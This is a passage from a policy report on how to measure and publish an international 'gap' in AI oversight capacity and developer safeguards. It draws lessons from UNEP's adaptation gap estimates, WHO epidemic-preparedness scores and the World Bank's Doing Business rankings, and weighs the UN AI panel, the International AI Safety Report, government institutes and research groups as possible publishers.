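|---|---|
| Estimated need in 2035 | 305 |
| International public finance in 2024 | 28.2–31.7 |
| Need minus present finance | 273–277 |
| Finance in 2035 if governments triple it | 85–120 |
| The same after inflation | About 61–88 |
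| Need minus tripled finance, after inflation | About 217–244 |

The gap of $273–277 billion is the difference between the need in 2035 and finance in 2024, so it shows how far finance would have to rise, not the shortfall in any single year. The second comparison uses the same year for need and finance but has to allow for inflation. UNEP estimates that tripled finance would cover 20–29% of the need, which gives the figures of $61–88 billion.

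The range for tripled finance is wide partly because it is unclear what governments promised to triple. Tripling the lower estimate for 2024 gives $85 billion a year, while tripling the $40 billion that governments had promised to reach by 2025 gives $120 billion. UNEP's range therefore seems to cover both interpretations of the pledge.

Other choices also affect the size of the gap. The finance in the table comes from developed countries, but developing countries also gave each other $9.6 billion in 2024, up from $3.8 billion in 2019. Counting that money would reduce the gap to about $264–267 billion. The table also excludes developing countries' own spending on adaptation, so part of the gap may already have funding. But the gap could also be larger, because the estimate leaves out the private sector's own needs, which could double the total.

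None of this casts much doubt on whether a gap exists. UNEP's estimate of the need is almost ten times present finance, so the gap would disappear only if that estimate were roughly ten times too high. This makes the adaptation gap more robust than the emissions gap, even though the adaptation goal is vaguer.

The shortfall against assessed need is also far larger than the shortfall against pledges. At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, governments agreed to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level to $40 billion by 2025. In 2024 they were $8–12 billion short of that goal. UNEP thinks they could still have met it, because development banks probably increased their funding in 2025. Even if governments met the goal, more than $260 billion of the estimated annual need would remain unmet.

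Because UNEP counts money, it does not directly measure how safe people are. A country could receive all the finance it needs and spend it badly, and UNEP warns that weak institutions are holding back adaptation. A country could also become safer through a cheap change, such as a better building code, that would barely show up in the finance figures.

At the 2025 summit in Belém, governments adopted 59 voluntary indicators of progress on adaptation. The indicators give countries a common list of what to track in areas such as water, food and health. They do not specify how much progress is enough, so an analyst could use them to show whether a country is improving but would still need a benchmark to calculate a gap.

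A report on the AI capacity gap could estimate the cost of needs in two ways, as UNEP did. Analysts could estimate the cost of a standard testing team in every country, then compare the total with what governments ask for in their own AI plans. If the two estimates were within a fifth of each other, as UNEP's were, the report could give both to show that its conclusion holds with either one. If they differed by a factor of ten, it would be too early to publish a single figure.

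### Minimum capacities instead of an outcome

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments agreed on what countries should be able to do in a health emergency. The International Health Regulations (2005) require every country to develop minimum capacities for detecting and controlling disease. Countries first had to assess themselves each year, but many did so poorly or not at all. The WHO added an external assessment in 2016, according to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*.

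This assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, is voluntary. Local experts first evaluate their own country, and then a team of outside specialists and experts from other countries does its own evaluation there, as *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* explains.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, describe the scoring used between 2016 and 2019. Evaluators gave each country a score from one to five on 49 indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories and emergency response:

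| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No capacity |
| 2 | Limited capacity |
| 3 | Developed capacity |
| 4 | Demonstrated capacity |
| 5 | Sustainable capacity |

The average score across 96 countries was 2.70. If a publisher chose "demonstrated capacity", a score of 4, as the benchmark, the average country would be 1.3 points short. Countries scored highest on detecting disease, at 3.23 on average, and lower on responding to it, at 2.59. The gap would therefore be 0.77 points for detection and 1.41 for response, so a government or donor could see where to start.

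#### What COVID-19 showed

The COVID-19 pandemic severely tested these scores. In 2016, the United States scored 82% of the maximum and Bangladesh 46%, but the United States later recorded four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people. Lee and colleagues caution that Americans are older on average and more often have conditions that make the disease worse, so comparing two countries does not settle whether the scores are meaningful.

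Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared 91 countries and adjusted for differences such as age and access to health care. They looked separately at COVID-19 and at deaths from other communicable diseases in 2019:

| Deaths | Association with a higher score |
|---|---|
| Other communicable diseases, 2019 | Fewer deaths |
| COVID-19, first 3 months | More recorded deaths |
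| COVID-19, first 6 months | No significant association |
| COVID-19, first 12 months | No significant association |

For ordinary communicable diseases, each additional percentage point in the score was associated with a 0.03 decrease in the logarithm of the death rate. If the logarithm is natural, a country scoring ten points higher would have a death rate about 26% lower (1 − e^−0.3). The study can't show that the capacities caused the difference, since well-prepared countries may have other advantages that the researchers did not adjust for. But it suggests that the scores measured something relevant to familiar diseases.

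The COVID-19 results may make the scores look worse than they were. A country with good laboratories finds more cases and records more deaths, so better preparation can make its results look worse. Lee and colleagues give this as a likely reason why countries with higher scores reported more infections. Jain and colleagues tried to correct for differences in testing at 12 months and still found no significant benefit from a higher score, but their correction was incomplete because they lacked testing data for 32 of the 91 countries.

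Jain and colleagues think the evaluation also had real weaknesses in what it measured. It focused on whether a country had policies, procedures and systems, and paid less attention to their quality or to how quickly the country could expand them. In April 2020, the United States had carried out almost four million tests, while Nigeria, with well over half as many people, had carried out nearly 7,000. A country might have a suitable laboratory but be unable to buy enough tests when other countries wanted them too.

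Political leaders also made many of the important decisions, often outside the public health agencies that the evaluation examined. Public behaviour mattered more than usual because there were no vaccines at first. A good score for a health ministry could not show whether a president would follow its advice or whether people would stay at home.

The WHO used minimum capacities as its standard, so it did not have to agree on an acceptable number of deaths, but it did have to assume that those capacities would lead to good results. That assumption held fairly well for known diseases but poorly for a new one that spread worldwide.

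The closest AI equivalent is a gap in countries' capacity to oversee AI. A testing institute might handle familiar problems such as fraud well but be unprepared for a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities faster than anyone can repair them. Counting its staff would not reveal this weakness. A publisher could ask how long the institute took to test the last major model, or simulate several developers releasing dangerous models in the same week.

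Assessments of AI developers' safeguards still rely heavily on written policies, much as the WHO's assessments relied on the existence of systems. A developer could have a complete plan for shutting down a dangerous model but never have practised it. Exercises would give better evidence, although they can't reproduce an emergency that nobody has imagined.

### When the missing goal changes the answer

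A publisher can find out how much the lack of an agreed goal matters by calculating the gap against every benchmark a reasonable critic might propose. If all the benchmarks show a large gap, the result is useful even before governments agree on one of them. The adaptation gap meets this condition easily. The 2026 emissions gap meets it less well, because the central estimates all show a gap but the largest is four times the smallest.

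The same would hold for some AI safeguards. The informal 2025 estimate put the typical frontier developer near RAND's second security level, so the developer would have fallen short whether its models needed the third level or the fourth. Critics could dispute the size of the gap without changing the conclusion that security had to improve.

The invented example of 40 countries and 300 AI evaluators would fail the test, because a low enough minimum could make the gap disappear. Without better evidence of how many evaluators a country needs, the published gap would mostly reflect the publisher's choice of minimum.

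Measuring a gap against several benchmarks works only if everyone wants to move in the same direction, as governments did on warming. Nobody objects in principle to better preparation for floods or epidemics either. The same is true of most elements of AI capacity, since few governments would object to having more people who understand the technology.

Protection against theft of AI models is different, because some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. They consider this openness a benefit, but their critics consider it a danger. No level of security against theft makes sense as a goal for such a developer, since there is nothing left to steal. The publisher of a gap report could measure the security of developers that intend to keep their weights secret. But the sceptics are right that governments would first have to decide whether the others should be allowed to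 publish theirs.

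## Who could publish an AI gap report, and whether it would change pledges

Even a carefully measured AI gap might not lead any government to pledge more. Climate gap reports have appeared every year since 2010, but the evidence that they have increased pledges is weaker than it seems. Research on international rankings is a better guide to when governments respond to being compared.

### Climate policy since 2015

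Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies fell sharply after 2015 and then stopped falling:

| Year of projection | Warming by 2100 under current policies |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.6°C |
| 2021–2024 | 2.7°C |
| 2025 | 2.6°C |
| 2026 | 2.7°C |

Neither the 0.9°C fall in the projection nor the flat years since 2021 show what effect gap reports had, though supporters could cite the first and critics the second. UNEP and the tracker published throughout both periods, so the reports alone can't explain the difference.

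Other causes are easy to find. In 2025, Climate Action Tracker quoted Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute crediting the Paris Agreement with reforms and investment that "would simply not have happened without it". Renewable energy was also growing for commercial reasons. Gap reports may have contributed to the treaty or the reforms, but nobody can observe the same decade without the reports.

The flat years are also weak evidence that gap reports failed. According to Climate Action Tracker, positive and negative actions have cancelled each other out, with the United States, Canada and New Zealand all reversing climate policies. If gap reports had persuaded some governments to take 0.1°C off the projection while others added 0.1°C, the projection would still be flat. An effect of that size would also be hard to distinguish from changes in data and methods. The fall in 2025 came largely from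 a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100, and the rise in 2026 came mostly from updated data and refined projections.

UNEP reviewed the first ten years of its emissions gap reports in *Lessons from a decade of emissions gap assessments* (2019). Christensen and Olhoff, the reports' two scientific editors, called the period "a decade lost". Emissions had grown by an average of 1.6% a year from 2008 to 2017, reaching 53.5 GtCO2e in 2017. The early gap reports had projected almost exactly that level for 2020 if governments adopted no new climate policies after 2005.

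The gap had also grown. For the 2°C limit, it rose from 8–10 GtCO2e for 2020, as UNEP estimated in 2014, to 13–15 GtCO2e for 2030. Christensen and Olhoff attributed this rise to the failure to close the earlier gap. They attributed the overall growth also to the Paris Agreement's stricter limits and to more demanding pathways for 1.5°C. These last two factors changed the benchmark, so a larger gap doesn't reliably show that the reports failed.

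The review compared emissions with earlier projections, but did not estimate what governments would have pledged without UNEP's gap reports. UNEP's announcement of the review, *From “lost decade” of climate action, hope emerges* (2019), called the gap report "hugely influential" and also reported that emissions had grown. Both could be true if the report influenced journalists and negotiators more than energy ministries.

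There is more direct evidence that people use these assessments. Indian officials quoted the tracker's rating when it was favourable, and claimants have cited the tracker in court. Neither example shows whether a government raised its pledge as a result.

### Rankings that did change policy

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons study whether governments change their behaviour when someone publicly compares them. Their best-known case is Doing Business, an annual World Bank report that scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a company could do things such as enforce a contract or register. By its 2020 edition, the report covered 190 countries, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group.

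The Bank began publishing the data in 2001 but did not rank countries overall until the middle of the decade. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that after the rankings began, governments sped up reforms that cut the time and cost of starting a business. Because the underlying data were already public, this is better evidence that the comparison itself mattered than the climate record provides. It is still not an experiment, since the Bank ranked many countries at once and another change at the same time could explain the faster reforms.

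More than 50 governments set up or designated committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared them with the rest:

| | With a committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The two groups were similar in income, economic growth, type of government, World Bank loans and initial rank. But a government that sets up a reform committee probably wants reform already. The researchers also had no start dates for the committees, so they couldn't compare a country before and after it set one up. So the ranking may have caused only part of the difference of 1.5 reforms a year.

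Governments with committees also gained almost twice as many places per reform, which suggests that they chose the reforms that the index rewarded. Companies wouldn't always notice those reforms. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that compared the index, which measures formal rules, with surveys of firms. It found that some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries.

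The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that the index's ranking encouraged competition and led many governments to start reforms. It also found that agencies in several countries later pursued deeper reforms that the indicators did not measure.

Political leaders were open about wanting a better rank. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries about the index. Officials from half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Russia's target was to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Many hoped that a better rank would attract investment, and a survey experiment by the researchers gave some support for this. Professional investors assessed opportunities differently when they were given different ranking information.

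The second case is a US government report on human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by number*, found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime if the report covered them, and also if the US government put them on a "watch list". A powerful government published this report, so the same list from a research institute might have had less effect.

#### What this implies for AI

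In both cases, the publisher named individual countries and asked for something a government could do fairly quickly, such as pass a law or abolish a procedure. Someone with money or power was also paying attention. UNEP's global gap has none of these features, and no minister has to explain a worldwide shortfall of 16 GtCO2e. The tracker does name countries, but emissions change more slowly than permit rules, and its broad rating categories can hide progress.

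An AI gap report would be more likely to change pledges if it recorded, for each country, whether the government had a testing institute, a budget for it and legal access to models. Governments with a capacity gap would also want to impress donors, who could use the report to decide whom to fund.

Safeguards would be harder to improve this way. Doing Business encouraged governments to remove burdens from companies, which companies supported. Closing a safeguards gap would usually require new burdens, and the governments that could impose them are competing to lead in AI. A bad rating might still embarrass a developer in front of its customers or investors, but the research on rankings does not test that.

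A publisher could also test its own influence, which UNEP never did. Suppose it can assess 40 countries and rates a random 20 in the first year. A year later, eight of the rated countries (40%) have funded a testing team, compared with three of the others (15%). The best estimate would be that the rating raised the share by 25 percentage points, though with so few countries the margin of error would be wide. Unrated governments might act early because they expected a rating the next year, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The method wouldn't work for frontier developers, since there are too few to divide into groups.

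### Doing Business and pressure on the publisher

The World Bank chose a single rank for its Doing Business index because it was easy to understand. In a 2005 staff report quoted by Doshi and colleagues, the Bank's researchers compared the ranking to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". By 2017, the Doing Business website had almost five million visitors a year. Between 2010 and 2017, the index got about 65% of the online media mentions in a comparison of eight similar indices.

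The attention gave governments and campaigners reasons to fight over the index's contents. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization criticised it for ignoring what deregulation did to workers, and the Bank eventually dropped the components on labour. China led an effort to remove the rankings. In 2018, critics complained that repeated changes to the index's method looked politically motivated. Even so, Doshi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the index had survived pushback from China and Russia.

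Two years later, the Bank ended it after finding irregularities in the data. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, concluded that the Bank's own senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition, while the Bank was seeking more capital from the member governments it ranked.

An AI gap report that affected investment or regulation would face this problem, and its publisher should prepare before the first edition. The publisher could choose its method before collecting the data, record every later change with a reason, and release enough of the data for outsiders to repeat the calculation. The staff who calculate the gap should also not report to the people who raise money from the governments or companies concerned.

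The publisher could reduce the stakes by not ranking countries. A country that improves can still fall in a ranking if others improve faster. The countries without reform committees made an average of 1.2 reforms a year and still dropped 13 places. The same reforms would have reduced their gap to a fixed benchmark. Reporting gaps is fairer in this respect, though it probably attracts less attention than a ranking.

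### A UN body or an independent group

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker are two kinds of publisher. UNEP has a mandate from governments and invites their comments. It mainly publishes a collective result, though it also reports on the large economies individually. Governments can't easily dismiss a UN report as the work of campaigners. Climate Action Tracker can rate a country's efforts "Critically insufficient" without anyone's permission, but governments have no duty to respond.

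Doing Business shows that an intergovernmental body can name countries and have a large effect on them, but also why it might prefer not to name them. UNEP refused when the US government asked it to remove American data in 2025, but governments have less reason to make such requests when a report gives a global total instead of figures for each country.

Climate policy gets some of the advantages of both. The tracker publishes national ratings under its own name, and UNEP uses the tracker's data in a report that governments receive through the UN. If a government objects to its rating, the dispute is with the tracker and the UN's figure for the world survives. AI has candidates for both roles:

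| Candidate | Independence | Access to data | Speed | Standing with the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Formally independent of governments, companies and the UN | Existing research | A report every year, with shorter briefs in between | UN mandate, but the US voted against appointing its members |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists write it, and the chair has the final say | Published sources | Six months for the first interim version | Both supported its launch in 2023 |
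| Government AI institutes | Part of a government | The best, where developers or the law allow testing | Can test a model around its release | Each is credible mainly at home |
| Research and campaign groups | Independent of governments, dependent on funders | Public documents and voluntary surveys | A few months | None officially |

#### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. It has 40 experts, who held their first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report four months later.

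Governments disagreed from the start about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 experts work mainly for American ones.

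The resolution asks for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may inform governments but not tell them what to do. It could still calculate a gap, for example by reporting how many more AI evaluators the world would need if governments wanted every country to have 20. If the panel chose the figure of 20 itself, it would come much closer to prescribing policy. UNEP's work is divided in the same way in principle, since governments set the temperature goal, although UNEP interprets it.

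The panel is also restricted to synthesising existing research, so someone else would first have to count the evaluators or inspect the safeguards. The panel can issue thematic briefs quickly, but a disputed gap figure would be safer in the annual report, which gets more scientific scrutiny.

The panel also lacks the line-by-line government approval that gives climate science its political weight. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries this way. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that this helps governments accept the findings, but that a full cycle takes five to seven years and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach agreement.

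Pouget and colleagues recommended splitting the work. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, and another body would publish an annual scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists might weaken the treatment of risk without gaining the political support the UN can provide. Governments then created an independent panel that reports annually, which is close to the option Pouget and colleagues had advised against. The panel's blunt warning about safeguards in July suggests that the concern about weaker treatment of risk was exaggerated. The concern about political support is still reasonable, because governments can more easily ignore a report they had no part in writing.

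#### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned this report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, with the support of the other governments there. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired it. Experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent, but Bengio had full editorial control. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was too negative.

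The report would suit a safeguards gap, because it covers the capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose AI and the methods for reducing those risks. It would be less suited to a capacity gap, which concerns countries that may have no advanced AI. In its original form, the report also had no way to use confidential data from companies or governments. For example, it could have reviewed what was publicly known about security against theft, but not a developer's actual defences.

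The report's scope also affects who will accept its findings. Pouget and colleagues expected a narrow focus on advanced AI risks to frustrate countries, including China, that worry more about missing the benefits. A broader report might lose the interest of the United States and the United Kingdom. American support at Bletchley came from an earlier administration, so it is weak evidence of the present one's views.

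#### Government institutes

Government testing institutes can get information that the other candidates can't, because some developers let them test models before release and the EU AI Office can now demand access. But an institute has a conflict of interest when it grades its own country's companies, and it will be accused of bias when it grades a rival country's. An American finding that a Chinese developer lacked safeguards would persuade few people in Beijing, and a Chinese finding about an American developer would persuade few in Washington. Staff at the American centre reportedly answer informally to the White House, which would add to the distrust.

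The institutes could publish a report jointly. Pouget and colleagues considered the institutes' international network a logical host for an annual report on advanced AI, but thought its future uncertain. They also suggested the OECD, which has done similar work well but doesn't include China, and the International Science Council, which is less politically contentious but has weaker funding. An institute could also supply confirmed test results to an outside publisher without issuing ratings.

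#### Research and campaign groups

Outside groups already do the work closest to a safeguards gap report. The Future of Life Institute grades American and Chinese developers on the same scale, which government institutes would find politically difficult. But it has limited access to company data, and companies can dismiss its grades by pointing to its history of campaigning.

A consortium could answer part of that complaint. Companies would find it harder to blame a bad result on one organisation's politics if research groups from several countries, with different views on openness and catastrophic risk, had agreed on the criteria in advance. Including a Chinese institute would help the consortium get data and credibility in China, but the consortium would have to be sure the institute could publish criticism of Chinese developers.

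An independent consortium is therefore the best publisher for a report on safeguards, with government institutes confirming test results where they can. A UN agency is better placed to report on capacity, because governments have to open their ministries to the assessor and UNDP has already persuaded 26 of them to do so. The scientific panel could review both sets of figures and present the totals to governments. The panel would then not have to rate the countries and companies it must work with.

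### The UN timetable for 2027

Governments will have two opportunities in 2027 to supply what these publishers lack: the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 3–4 May and the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September. The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea became the Dialogue's co-chairs in October 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They will lead the consultations on common understandings that feed into the review.

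The scientific panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but presenting them does not give it a part in the negotiations. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led the safety discussions at the first Dialogue. In Finlay (2026), *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, and they want a formal channel for the panel's evidence before the May meeting.

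They also want the UN to assemble a common baseline for AI safety from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the OECD's principles. They think developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. If governments adopted even one such threshold, the publisher of a safeguards gap report could use it instead of choosing its own. Governments are unlikely to adopt one at the May meeting, because its task is to agree on priority areas and they still disagree about the scope of AI governance.

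A more realistic aim is wording that someone can measure. If the text said only "strengthen national capacity", the report's publisher would have to set the minimum. With "every country should be able to test AI systems in its main languages", an analyst would still need a definition of testing but could start counting which countries can do it. A pilot count of AI capacity would be most useful while the co-chairs are still consulting governments on the text, a window of about five months from December 2026.
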